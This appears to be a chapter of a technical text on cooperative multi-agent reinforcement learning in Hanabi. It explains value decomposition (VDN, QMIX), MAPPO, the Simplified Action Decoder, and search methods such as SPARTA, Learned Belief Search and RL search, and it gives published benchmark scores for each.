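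### Independent Q-learning

At the other extreme, each agent can learn alone. In independent Q-learning, agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q^i(\tau^i, a^i)$ of the return that follows if it takes action $a^i$ after history $\tau^i$ and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate towards the target

$$y^i = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q^i(\tau^i_{t+1}, a),$$

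which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next action.

Each agent treats its partners as part of the environment, but they are learning too. In Cat and Dog, suppose Bob starts by choosing among his three options at random. Removing the wall then earns −4.83 on average, using the light earns 0.17 and ending the game earns 1, so Alice learns to end the game. Bob now gets practice only when Alice tries something else. If he learns to name an animal he can see, removing the wall becomes worth 5, and Alice's earlier estimate is wrong even though the rules have not changed. An agent may also credit its own last action for a reward that came from something a partner did out of its sight.

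Q-learning for a single agent in a fully observed world converges to the right values if the agent explores enough. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning has no such guarantee when each agent in a team learns independently, but that it often works surprisingly well.

### Dividing the team's value among its members

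Value decomposition keeps separate networks for the agents but trains them together. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, the estimate of the team's return is a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau^1, \dots, \tau^N, a^1, \dots, a^N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q^i(\tau^i, a^i).$$

Training compares only the sum of the $Q^i$ with the target, $r_t + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a} Q^i(\tau^i_{t+1}, a)$, and uses the error to adjust all the networks. An individual $Q^i$ need not equal any expected return. The partners still change as they learn, but the target assumes that every agent will take its best next action. Independent Q-learning does not correct for a partner's random exploration in this way, as Hu and Foerster note in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

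Each term in the sum depends on only one agent's action, so the agents maximise the sum if each maximises its own term. With five agents and 20 actions each, they compare 100 values in total instead of one for each of the 3.2 million joint actions. Separate agents can also carry out the resulting policy, because agent $i$ can compute $Q^i$ from its own history.

A sum is more restrictive than necessary. QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, allows any combination that never falls when one agent's value rises:

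$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q^i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Each agent can still maximise alone. Take any joint action: if the first agent switches to the action that maximises $Q^1$, then $Q^1$ cannot fall and the other agents' values stay the same, so $Q_{\text{tot}}$ cannot fall either. The same is true as each of the other agents switches in turn. They end up with the joint action they would choose separately, so no joint action has a higher $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

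QMIX combines the agents' values in a "mixing network" whose weights cannot be negative. Other networks set these weights from the full state, so the same individual values can count differently in different situations. After training, the agents need neither these networks nor the full state.

A small game from Rashid and colleagues shows how QMIX's extra freedom can help a team earn more. The first agent chooses which of two games the pair will play. The first game pays 7 whatever they do. In the second, each agent picks A or B, and the team earns 0 if both pick A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both pick B. When training covers all joint actions equally, VDN's best-fitting sum for the second game gives a value of only 6.5 when both pick B. VDN therefore chose the first game and earned 7, while QMIX represented the payoffs accurately and earned 8.

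### A payoff matrix that misleads both methods

QMIX also fails when an agent's best action depends on what its partner does at the same moment. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a game in which two agents simultaneously choose A, B or C. The table shows each payoff and, in brackets, the value from the best-fitting sum when all nine joint actions are equally common in training.

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
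|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 8 (−6.2) | −12 (−4.9) | −12 (−4.9) |
| First agent: B | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |
| First agent: C | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |

Each fitted value is the row average plus the column average minus the overall average. A has an average payoff of −5.3, and B and C each average −4, so the sum ranks A last for both agents, although they do best when both choose A. In the experiment, VDN learned to play C and B and QMIX learned to play B and C, each for a payoff of 0 instead of 8. To reach 8 from there, both agents have to switch to A together, because if only one switches, the payoff falls to −12.

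The failure depends on which joint actions appear in training. Son and colleagues made the agents choose at random throughout training, to test only what each method could represent. If the agents had mostly played A together, a sum fitted to those games could have ranked A first. Amato describes a version of QMIX that uses this by giving some joint actions more weight in training. Amato also describes a later method, QPLEX, that can in principle represent every case in which the agents' separate best choices together make the best joint action. In Hanabi only one player acts at a time, so simultaneous choices cannot clash within a turn.

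### Policy gradients with a shared critic

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Each agent has an "actor", a network that gives $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A second network, the "critic", supplies the expectation. If $V(x_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the return from step $t$ onwards, an estimate of how much better the last action did is

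$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t).$$

The critic is needed only in training, so its input $x_t$ may include things the agent cannot see, which makes the estimates less noisy. For example, a sensible hint can be followed by a poor score because the cards were bad, and a critic that is given the cards can account for that. The input needs to include the agents' histories as well as the state. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learned Belief Search* that future returns also depend on these histories, because the agents' policies do.

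MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), which Yu, Velu and colleagues tested in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), limits how far each update can move a policy. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, each actor maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,\hat{A}_t\right),$$

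where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. With $\delta = 0.2$, for instance, training gains nothing by raising the probability of a good action from 0.5 to more than 0.6 in one update.

Yu and colleagues also tested IPPO, an independent version whose critic receives only the agent's own observations. In two-player Hanabi, IPPO averaged 24.00 points across training runs to MAPPO's 23.89, but with five players it averaged 20.75 to MAPPO's 23.04. The two performed similarly in most of the study's battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each unit is a separate agent with limited sight, and both usually did at least as well as QMIX. How much the critic's extra information helps therefore depends on the game.

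### How conventions arise in self-play

Conventions arise in these methods because self-play reinforces small accidents, not because any of the methods contains a rule for inventing signals. Suppose Alice happens to switch the light on slightly more often for cats than for dogs. Bob then earns slightly more reward on average by guessing "cat" than "dog" when the light is on, so he does it more often. This in turn makes Alice earn more by switching the light on for cats, so she does it more consistently. If the first accident had gone the other way, the pair would have settled on the opposite code. Both codes earn the same reward, so the choice depends on the random numbers in the training run.

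In Hanabi, this process produces conventions that *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes as highly specialised. The process can also stall before a convention forms, for example if Alice settles on removing the wall.

### Why exploration blurs a signal

A common way for agents to try new actions is ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent takes its greedy action (the one with the highest estimated value) with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks at random from all $|A|$ actions. Hu and Foerster work out what this does to a partner's inferences. If agent $i$ sees its partner take action $a$, its private belief becomes

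$$P(\tau_t \mid \tau^i_t, a) \propto \left((1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[a^*(\tau_t) = a] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\right) B^i(\tau_t),$$

where $a^*(\tau_t)$ is the partner's greedy action if $\tau_t$ is the true record of the game. The first term keeps only the records in which the partner would have chosen $a$ deliberately. The second keeps every record, including those the action should have ruled out.

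The effect is large when a signal is reserved for rare cases. Suppose a player has 20 possible actions and would deliberately give a certain hint in only 1% of the cases its partner considers possible. Without exploration, a partner that sees the hint can be certain that this is one of those cases. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the probability is only 65%, and with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it is about a third. A partner that trains on these hints learns to give them less weight, so they become less useful to send.

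### The Simplified Action Decoder

BAD avoids this problem by randomising over whole prescriptions that the partner also knows, but it needs an explicit public belief. Hu and Foerster designed the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) to work without one, by giving partners one extra piece of information during training.

1. The acting agent works out its greedy action $a^*$.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$ it replaces this with a random action. The game carries out whichever action results.
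3. The partners see the action that the game carried out, as usual, and also receive $a^*$ as an extra input to their networks.

The partners can then base their inferences on $a^*$, which removes the terms in $\varepsilon$. As in BAD, they can rule out every record in which the acting agent would have chosen differently. The agents never calculate this update explicitly. Their recurrent networks have to learn something like it from experience, and the extra input makes this easier. At test time nobody explores, so the action that the partners see is the greedy action, and they can feed it into the extra input themselves without a hidden channel.

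Hu and Foerster first tried this in a two-move game in which a pair can earn 8 points without communicating and 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. Independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5, and the same learner with the greedy action as an extra input averaged 9.97 over 100 runs.

In the Hanabi experiments, SAD was combined with VDN, and each version was trained 13 times. With five players, the average score rose from 21.18 for VDN alone to 22.06 with SAD. With two players, it rose only from 23.83 to 23.87, an increase about the size of the statistical error, though the share of perfect games rose from 45% to 48%. With three players, SAD made no clear difference. Adding a second training task, predicting hidden features of the game, helped in two-player games but lowered the average score with more players.

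### Self-play scores in Hanabi

The table gives average self-play scores without search, under the published rules. Bard and colleagues tested Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, and ACHA, an actor-critic method, when they proposed Hanabi as a challenge. For the methods from independent Q-learning onwards, the scores are from the best training run.

| Learner | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
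|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.97 | 23.69 | 22.76 | 21.29 |
| VDN | 23.96 | 23.99 | 23.79 | 21.80 |
| SAD | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.08 | 23.81 | 23.47 | 22.25 |
| IPPO | 24.19 | 23.87 | 23.06 | 22.54 |
| MAPPO | 24.23 | 24.01 | 23.71 | 23.16 |

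The strong result for independent Q-learning suggests that much of the progress came from better networks and more training, and less from new ways to coordinate. Hu and Foerster ran 6,400 games in parallel on one machine and trained for 72 hours. With this setup, even their simplest learner scored slightly higher than BAD, although BAD's designers had optimised it for the more lenient count. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Poot and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence. Its players could see their own cards, which removed the need for hints, yet the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO still averaged only 20.66.

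No program can average 25, because some shuffles make a perfect score impossible, for example by putting all the 1s at the bottom of the deck. But with three to five players, learned agents have scored well below programs that use conventions written by people. The best of these programs use a trick from puzzles in which people must guess the colour of their own hats. The players agree beforehand on a way to turn each hand into a number, and on a number for each possible hint. A player then gives the hint whose number matches the total for all the other players' hands, counted in a cycle like hours on a clock. Each of the others subtracts the numbers for the other hands in that total, which they can see, and is left with the number for their own. One hint therefore gives each of them information about their own hand, and the programs achieve near-perfect scores. Hu and Foerster suggest that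 SAD may fall short of these programs because it does not deliberately search among possible conventions.

More recent studies have aims other than setting a self-play record. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* trains one agent on several versions of the game at once, and still uses independent Q-learning as a baseline. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests general-purpose language models. The best models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 mini, both from 2025, scored at about the lower quartile of human scores in a collection of 80,699 games.

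MAPPO's 24.23 is the highest two-player score in the table. Grooten and colleagues report that by 2022, a learned policy combined with search during play had reached 24.62.

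## Search by one agent while its partners follow the agreed policy

A trained policy has to supply an action for every situation in the game, and a network of limited size will choose badly in some of them. Search uses extra computation on the one situation an agent faces. A chess program does this by trying out moves from the current position, but a Hanabi player doesn't fully know the position because it cannot see its own cards. It first has to work out which hands it might hold, and this depends on how its partners choose their actions.

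Lerer and colleagues solved this problem by prior agreement. In the simpler form of their method, SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents), only one agent searches. Before the game, all agents know the blueprint policy and agree on one agent, the searcher, that may depart from it. The others follow the blueprint throughout. Since their policies are fixed and known, the searcher can treat them as part of the environment and faces a partially observable problem with a single decision-maker.

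### How the searcher chooses an action

In Hanabi, the searcher proceeds as follows.

1. It lists the hands it might hold and gives each a probability by counting the cards it cannot see.
2. When a partner acts, the searcher goes through the list and works out what the blueprint would have told the partner to do if the searcher held each hand. It removes the hands that would have led to a different action and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.
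3. When it receives a hint or sees a new card, it removes the hands that no longer fit and adjusts the probabilities for the new card count.
4. On its own turn, it draws hands at random from this private belief. For each legal action, it runs rollouts that start with that action and continue to the end of the game, with everyone (including the searcher) following the blueprint.
5. It averages the scores for each action. If the best average beats that of the blueprint's action by more than a threshold, which is 0.05 points in Hanabi, it plays the better action. Otherwise it follows the blueprint.

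For a deterministic blueprint, the second step applies Bayes' rule in the same form as the coordinator's update of the public belief, but the searcher also uses its private observations. The searcher needs no prescriptions, because it only has to choose an action for its actual history. The list of possible hands is long but manageable. With 25 kinds of card, a five-card hand has at most $25^5$ possibilities, just under 10 million, and hints and partners' actions soon rule out most of them.

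The rollouts estimate

$$Q_{\pi_b}(\tau^i, a) = \sum_{\tau} B^i(\tau)\, Q_{\pi_b}(\tau, a),$$

the expected return if the searcher plays $a$ now and everyone follows the blueprint $\pi_b$ afterwards. To save time, the program runs at least 100 rollouts per action and then stops simulating any action whose average is more than two standard deviations below the best. Together with the threshold, this reduces the number of rollouts about tenfold. The threshold also raised the score when rollouts were plentiful, perhaps because the blueprint's own moves leave better opportunities for later searches.

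When the searcher departs from the blueprint, its partners may misread what it does, but the rollouts account for this. Suppose that under the blueprint, a hint of "green" means that the card is playable. If the searcher gives this hint about a card that is not playable, its partner will play the card and the team will lose a life, in the rollouts as in the real game. The searcher will choose this hint only if the benefit outweighs losing the life. The searcher needs to know how its partner will respond, but not what its partner believes.

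### An example with three possible hands

The following example adapts an illustration by Lerer and colleagues. The searcher holds hand x with probability 1/2, y with probability 1/4 or z with probability 1/4. Its partner can see the hand. The blueprint tells the partner to take action A if the hand is x or z, and action B if it is y.

The partner takes action A, which rules out y. The remaining probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, so the searcher divides each by their sum, 3/4:

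$$P(x \mid A) = \frac{1/2}{3/4} = \frac23, \qquad P(z \mid A) = \frac{1/4}{3/4} = \frac13.$$

The searcher can now play a card or discard one. Suppose the rollouts show that playing is worth 1 with hand x and −1 with hand y or z, while discarding is worth 0.2 with any hand. The expected values are

$$Q(\text{play}) = \tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times (-1) = \tfrac13, \qquad Q(\text{discard}) = 0.2.$$

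If the blueprint would discard here, playing is better by about 0.13. This exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the searcher plays the card. Before the partner acted, playing was worth $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$, and discarding would have been better.

The result depends on the searcher being right about its partner's policy. If the partner would actually have taken action A with all three hands, the action reveals nothing. Playing is then still worth 0, and the searcher gives up 0.2 by relying on an overconfident belief.

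### What search guarantees

Lerer and colleagues prove a limit on how much search can cost the team. If $\pi_b$ is the blueprint and $\pi_s$ is the joint policy with search, then

$$J(\pi_s) \ge J(\pi_b) - \frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $T$ is the maximum length of the game, $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $n$ is the number of rollouts per decision ($N$ in the original). The proof covers a version of the method that divides the rollouts equally among the actions and has no threshold.

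It starts with a single decision. Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of an action and $\hat{Q}(a)$ the estimate from the rollouts. The searcher plays the action $\hat{a}$ with the highest estimate, so $\hat{Q}(\hat{a})$ is at least as high as the estimate for the blueprint's action $a_b$. If the true value of $\hat{a}$ is nevertheless lower, the cause must be errors in these two estimates:

$$Q(\hat{a}) - Q(a_b) \ge -2 \max_a \left|\hat{Q}(a) - Q(a)\right|.$$

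Each estimate is an average of $n/|A|$ independent rollouts whose results all lie within a range of width $\Delta$. By a standard inequality for such averages, the expected loss at this decision is at most $2\Delta|A|/\sqrt{n}$. The proof ends by replacing the blueprint with search one time step at a time, from the start of the game. Each replacement adds at most this much expected loss, and there are at most $T$ replacements.

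The proof assumes that the searcher's beliefs are exact, so that rollouts start from hands drawn with their true probabilities. Otherwise $\hat{Q}(a)$ approaches the wrong value, and more rollouts don't correct the error. Exact beliefs are possible because the searcher knows its own past actions and, from the prior agreement, its partners' fixed policies. Its beliefs stay exact even after it has departed from the blueprint many times. They become wrong if a partner also departs from the blueprint without the searcher's knowledge, which happens when two agents search independently.

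The bound is far too loose to predict results in Hanabi. With 20 actions, a range of 25 points, 60 turns and 10,000 rollouts per decision, it allows a loss of 600 points in a game where the maximum score is 25. The bound on the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of rollouts grows, but only experiments can show whether a realistic number is enough.

The theorem also does not guarantee that search will find the best joint policy. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, class this kind of search as a single step of policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly switches to the actions with the highest value under the current policy. In SPARTA, only one agent's actions can change, so search cannot make improvements that require several agents to change together. If Alice is the searcher in Cat and Dog and Bob's blueprint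 is to pass whenever he cannot see the animal, she will continue to remove the wall. But if his blueprint were to guess "cat" for a lit bulb and "dog" for a dark one, search would lead her to use the light and earn 10, even though the blueprint never has her use it. The benefit of search can therefore depend on what the partners would do in situations that the blueprint never reaches.

### Results in Hanabi

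Lerer and colleagues tested search with several blueprints in two-player Hanabi. These included SmartBot, a program with conventions written by people; DQN, an agent they trained by deep Q-learning; and SAD, in the version with the extra prediction task.

| Blueprint | Score without search | Score with one searcher | Perfect games without search | Perfect games with one searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
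| SmartBot | 22.99 | 24.21 | 29.6% | 59.1% |
| DQN | 23.45 | 24.30 | 46.8% | 63.5% |
| SAD | 24.08 | 24.53 | 56.1% | 71.1% |

These results date from 2019, and later programs have surpassed them. At the time, SmartBot with one searcher beat every learned policy that did not use search, though SmartBot alone scored more than a point below the best of them. No reliable statistics existed on the best human players. Very experienced players estimated that top pairs might reach a perfect score in 60% to 70% of two-player games if they aimed for one.

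Search also improved the programs that use the hat-puzzle trick. With three players, it raised one program's score from 24.20 to 24.83 and its share of perfect games from 49.1% to 85.9%. This program is a demanding test of search because its hints follow an elaborate code, and the searcher can read them only by applying the same code to every hand it might hold.

In a two-player game the searcher takes half the turns. Sokota and colleagues report that SPARTA departs from the blueprint on only a handful of these, so the gains in the table come from correcting a few decisions per game.

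The corrections require a lot of computation. With SmartBot as the blueprint, one game took about two core-hours (two hours on one processor core) and about 150,000 rollouts. A deeper search, which would also consider alternatives to the blueprint several moves ahead, could find better actions but would require even more computation. The number of possibilities grows quickly with each move because every newly drawn card is random.

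### Replacing the exact belief with a learned one

Part of this computation goes into keeping the beliefs exact. After every partner action, the searcher must run the blueprint once for each hand that is still possible. If the blueprint is a recurrent network, the searcher also needs the memory state the network would have for each hand. Learned Belief Search (LBS), which Hu and colleagues developed in 2021, avoids these calculations and also shortens the rollouts.

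LBS uses a second neural network to estimate the searcher's private belief. The designers let the blueprint play many games in a simulator and train the belief network to predict a player's hidden hand from that player's history. The simulator knows the true hand, so it can supply the right answers. The network predicts the cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

$$P(h \mid \tau^i) = \prod_{k} P(h_k \mid h_1, \dots, h_{k-1}, \tau^i),$$

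where $h_k$ is the $k$-th card. Each prediction takes the earlier ones into account, so the network can learn, for example, that the only red 5 cannot be in two positions. BAD stored a separate distribution for each card and had to correct for such overlaps afterwards. During play, the searcher draws hands from the belief network and discards any that contradict the hints or the visible cards.

LBS cuts off each rollout after a fixed number of moves, often 16, and adds the blueprint's estimate of the remaining return. The blueprint already learned to make this estimate during training with VDN, so no extra training is needed. Hu and colleagues also redesigned the blueprint so that its memory depends only on public information, while a separate part of the network handles the partner's visible hand. The program can then use one copy of the memory for all the sampled hands instead of replaying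 the game for each one.

They compared the methods on the same hardware, using the standard two-player game and versions with larger hands. In the seven-card version they reduced the maximum number of hint tokens from eight to four to keep the game difficult. The times are averages for a whole game.

| Cards per hand | Blueprint alone | SPARTA, one searcher | LBS, one searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
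| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 in 215 seconds | 24.48 in 47 seconds |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 in 1,747 seconds | 24.76 in 42 seconds |
| 7 | 23.67 | ran out of memory | 24.26 in 58 seconds |

In the standard game, LBS kept about 90% of SPARTA's improvement in less than a quarter of the time. Adding one card to each hand multiplies the number of possible hands by up to 25, which made SPARTA about eight times slower but did not slow LBS down. Even rollouts of a single move raised the score in the standard game to 24.26, and they took six seconds per game. With a larger blueprint that scored 24.42 without search, SPARTA reached 24.66 and LBS 24.62.

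Because the learned belief is only approximate, the theorem for SPARTA does not cover LBS. Longer rollouts did not always help LBS, which scored lower when it simulated every game to the end (24.42) than when it simulated 16 moves, although it took more than twice as long. Hu and colleagues suspect that full rollouts more often lead the searcher into situations that the blueprint rarely reached in training, where the belief network is less reliable. The network failed to produce enough legal hands in 0.1% of games with full rollouts, compared with 0.0083% with shortened ones, and the searcher then had to revert to the blueprint. The network's unreliability in unfamiliar situations matters because search is most useful when it finds good actions that the blueprint has neglected.

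A designer with a fixed training budget must also divide it between the two networks. In a 24-hour test, the best split was about 18 hours for the blueprint and six for the belief network. Training the blueprint for longer kept improving it, but performance with search got worse because the belief network had too little time to learn.

Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, improve the belief network during the game. At each step, their program draws possible situations from the current belief, simulates them one step forward with the policies the agents are actually using, and trains the network further on the results. The network can then specialise in situations close to the present one. Its error was measured by cross-entropy, which is lower when a prediction gives the true card a higher probability. With one searcher, the extra training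 reduced cross-entropy from 1.52 to 1.39 per card, compared with 1.73 for a simple estimate from the rules and hints. This took 10,000 training updates at each decision.

### Distilling search into a new policy

Another way to avoid searching during play is to search beforehand and train a network on the results. Lerer and colleagues did this with SmartBot. They collected decisions from 1.3 million games with one searcher and used them to train CloneBot, a small recurrent network that plays without search. If each game took the usual two core-hours, generating the data would have required about 2.6 million core-hours.

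CloneBot's network receives the player's history and the action SmartBot would choose. The second input turned out to be crucial, presumably because it lets the network fall back on SmartBot's rules, which are hard for a network to imitate. Training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid \tau^i)\, Q(\tau^i, a),$$

where $Q$ is the value that search estimated for each action. Simply copying the searcher's choices worked less well, because it forces the network to distinguish between actions of nearly equal value. Training it to predict every $Q$ was also worse, as the network then spends capacity on actions that nobody would play.

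In two-player games, SmartBot scored 22.99 without search and 24.21 with one searcher. CloneBot scored 23.32, so it kept about a quarter of the gain from search. CloneBot can also serve as a new blueprint. Once all agents know it, the searcher can again calculate exact beliefs, and CloneBot with one searcher scored 24.37.

In principle, designers could repeat this cycle many times, so that all the agents benefit from improvements that only one of them found by search. Lerer and colleagues warn that the process might never reach an optimal policy, even if the network copied the search results perfectly. One difficulty is that the search data contain good replies to SmartBot, but CloneBot's partner is another CloneBot.

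### More recent versions

Later work has kept the learned belief and changed how the searcher uses its estimates. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, retrain the policy network itself during play. Sokota and colleagues instead adjust the probabilities of the available actions:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_b(a)\, e^{\eta \hat{Q}(a)}.$$

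Here the blueprint $\pi_b$ gives some probability to every action, and the step size $\eta$ controls how strongly the estimates can change those probabilities. In the three-hand example, playing is worth 2/15 more than discarding. With $\eta = 30$, the update multiplies the odds of playing by $e^4$, or about 55. A blueprint probability of 10% for playing would rise to 86%, but one of 0.1% would rise only to about 5%. An action with a very low blueprint probability therefore needs a larger estimated advantage to become likely. This makes the searcher less likely to abandon the blueprint because of a noisy estimate, without the fixed threshold that SPARTA uses.

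The main recent successor is Ataraxos (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*), which was designed for games with a lot of hidden information. It is best known for defeating the most decorated human player of Stratego, a competitive board game with hidden pieces. The Hanabi version uses the same policy and belief networks as LBS but trains the policy by a different method. For each decision, it makes an update like the one above from 10,000 rollouts, and unlike LBS, it simulates every rollout to the end of the game. Training took two days for each policy and one day for each belief network on a single graphics processor.

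The next table compares Ataraxos with the 2019 results for one searcher. For each number of players, the blueprint in those results is the strongest learned policy that Lerer and colleagues used.

| Players | 2019 blueprint | 2019 blueprint with SPARTA | Ataraxos without search | Ataraxos with one searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.45 | 24.61 |
| 3 | 23.99 | 24.61 | 24.61 | 24.78 |
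| 4 | 23.81 | 24.49 | 24.47 | 24.68 |
| 5 | 23.01 | 23.91 | 23.49 | 24.01 |

With two to four players, the Ataraxos policy alone roughly matches the 2019 blueprints with search, so better training now achieves much of what once required search during play. Search by one player still helps, most of all in five-player games, where it raises the share of perfect games from 27% to 39%, even though that player takes only one turn in five and its partners follow the blueprint throughout.

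## Search by every agent at once

When only one agent searches, its partners follow the blueprint throughout, so half the moves in two-player Hanabi and four fifths in a five-player game are made without search. If every agent searches, their beliefs become harder to calculate. A searcher can interpret a partner's action because it knows which policy produced it. Once the partner searches too, what it would have done with each possible hand depends on its search as well as the blueprint.

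In the earlier three-hand example, the searcher raised its probability for hand x to 2/3 because the partner's blueprint was to take action A with both x and z. Suppose the partner now searches too, and its rollouts lead it to choose action B when the hand is z. Action A then shows that the hand is x, and playing the card is worth 1 instead of 1/3. The searcher can conclude this only if it knows which action the partner's search would have chosen for each hand.

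Lerer and colleagues solve this in multi-agent SPARTA, the second form of their method. Besides the blueprint, the agents agree on the search procedure, its budget and the random seed for its rollouts, so that any agent can repeat a partner's search and get the same result. They also need a shared rule for breaking ties, as with the coordinator's prescriptions.

### Range-search

In two-player Hanabi, Alice's search depends on Bob's cards, which she can see and he cannot. To interpret her action, Bob has to repeat her search for every hand he might hold, each time working out what she would have believed about her own cards. He then rules out the hands for which her search would have chosen a different action. Lerer and colleagues call this range-search. Alice has to run it too, even though she knows which hand Bob holds, because later searches depend on what her policy would have been if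 Bob had held a different hand, and both players must agree on that policy.

Bob may have nearly 10 million possible hands, so range-search can take up to 10 million times as much computation as a single search. The agents therefore agree on a limit, the "max range". If common knowledge leaves the acting agent with more possible histories than this, it follows the blueprint instead of searching. Every agent can count these histories, so they all know whether the acting agent searched.

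With this limit alone, the agents might search only rarely. But the number of possible histories for a past move often falls as the game goes on. Suppose Alice searches on the first move, when Bob could hold any of 10 million hands, and gives him a hint. The hint itself might leave only 100,000 of those hands possible. Later hints and revealed cards rule out more. The agents can therefore search first and postpone range-search until it is affordable:

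1. An agent searches and acts. All agents add the move to a queue of moves that still need range-search.
2. After each public observation, they remove the histories that no longer fit from every move in the queue.
3. When the oldest move in the queue has few enough histories left, all agents run range-search for it and update their beliefs. They then check the next move.
4. On its turn, an agent searches if the queue contains no moves by its partners. Otherwise it follows the blueprint.

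An agent that is waiting to interpret a partner's move can safely follow the blueprint, because the blueprint depends only on the agent's history and not on its beliefs. The partner can keep searching, because it knows its own past actions and that the others are following the blueprint. At least one agent can therefore always search. If the limit is zero, only the first player ever searches, and the method reduces to the single-agent version.

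### What the extra searches cost

Lerer and colleagues measured the effect of the limit in two-player Hanabi with SmartBot, the hand-written program, as the blueprint.

| Max range | Moves with search | Rollouts per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one searcher) | 50.0% | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56.2% | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65.1% | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 5.2 × 10⁷ | 24.46 |
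| 10,000 | 86.0% | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 24.48 |

The highest limit requires about 1,200 times as many rollouts as a single searcher and adds 0.27 points. Most of that gain is already present at a limit of 2,000. Raising it to 10,000 more than triples the rollouts but adds only 0.02 points, which is within the statistical error. Computing time grows more slowly than the number of rollouts, from about two core-hours per game to 90.

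With a limit of 2,000 and the learned SAD policy as the blueprint, multi-agent search scored 24.61, compared with 24.53 for one searcher. The share of perfect games rose from 71.1% to 75.5%. The SPARTA theorem also applies to this version, because range-search keeps the beliefs exact. The method needs much more computation with more players, because each player sees more cards and so has more possible histories.

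### Joint deviations

Even when every agent searches, multi-agent SPARTA can miss large improvements. In Cat and Dog, suppose the blueprint has Alice remove the wall, and has Bob name the animal if he sees it but pass if Alice uses the light. Alice's rollouts return 1 for ending the game, 5 for removing the wall and 0.5 for using the light, so she removes the wall. Bob repeats her search, once assuming the animal is a cat and once assuming it is a dog, and finds that she would remove the wall in both cases. He then sees the animal and names it, for a return of 5. Range-search had to cover only two histories, yet the agents still missed the return of 10 they could earn by changing together to a code that uses the light.

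More rollouts would not help, because every rollout assumes that all players follow the blueprint after the action being tested. So Alice never considers that Bob might also change. The agreement on how to search lets Bob interpret Alice's change, but it doesn't lead either of them to propose a change that depends on the other also changing.

### RL search

One could instead compare plans that change both players' next actions, but there are too many to list. For two moves in Hanabi, Fickinger and colleagues put the number at about $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$. Their method, RL search, resumes training the policy network during the game. Because the network treats similar situations alike, this training can improve its play in many of them without a separate calculation for each.

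When all players search, the method works as follows.

1. The program draws possible situations from the public belief, including both players' hands.
2. From each situation it simulates a short stretch of play, with occasional random actions. If the game has not ended by then, it adds the blueprint's estimate of the remaining return.
3. It trains a copy of the blueprint network on these simulations by Q-learning, mixing in some of the original training data to keep the process stable. In Hanabi this takes 10,000 updates.
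4. It compares the new policy with the blueprint on 10,000 sampled continuations. If the new policy is better by at least 0.035 points, every player uses it for their next move.

Because the training changes the policy for both players, Alice can learn a new signal while Bob learns to respond to it. The training starts from the public belief, so the result does not depend on anything only one player knows, and each player could in principle compute it alone. But the fine-tuned policy has to work for every hand that common knowledge allows, while a lone searcher can concentrate on the hands it might actually face.

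Fickinger and colleagues trained a blueprint that averaged 24.23 and tested each method on 2,000 games. They gave multi-agent SPARTA about as much computing time per game as multi-agent RL search. They also tried a harder version of Hanabi with at most two hint tokens instead of eight.

| Two-player game | Blueprint | SPARTA, all search | RL search, all search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.23 | 24.61 | 24.62 |
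| At most two hint tokens | 22.99 | 23.67 | 23.76 |

The 24.61 here comes from a new run with this blueprint and matches the earlier SAD result by coincidence. In the standard game, the difference of 0.01 is smaller than the statistical error. With two hint tokens, RL search has a clearer advantage, and it gets a perfect score in 31.0% of games, compared with 26.9% for SPARTA. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this to joint deviations, though they do not count how many the program found. RL search took 180 seconds per move.

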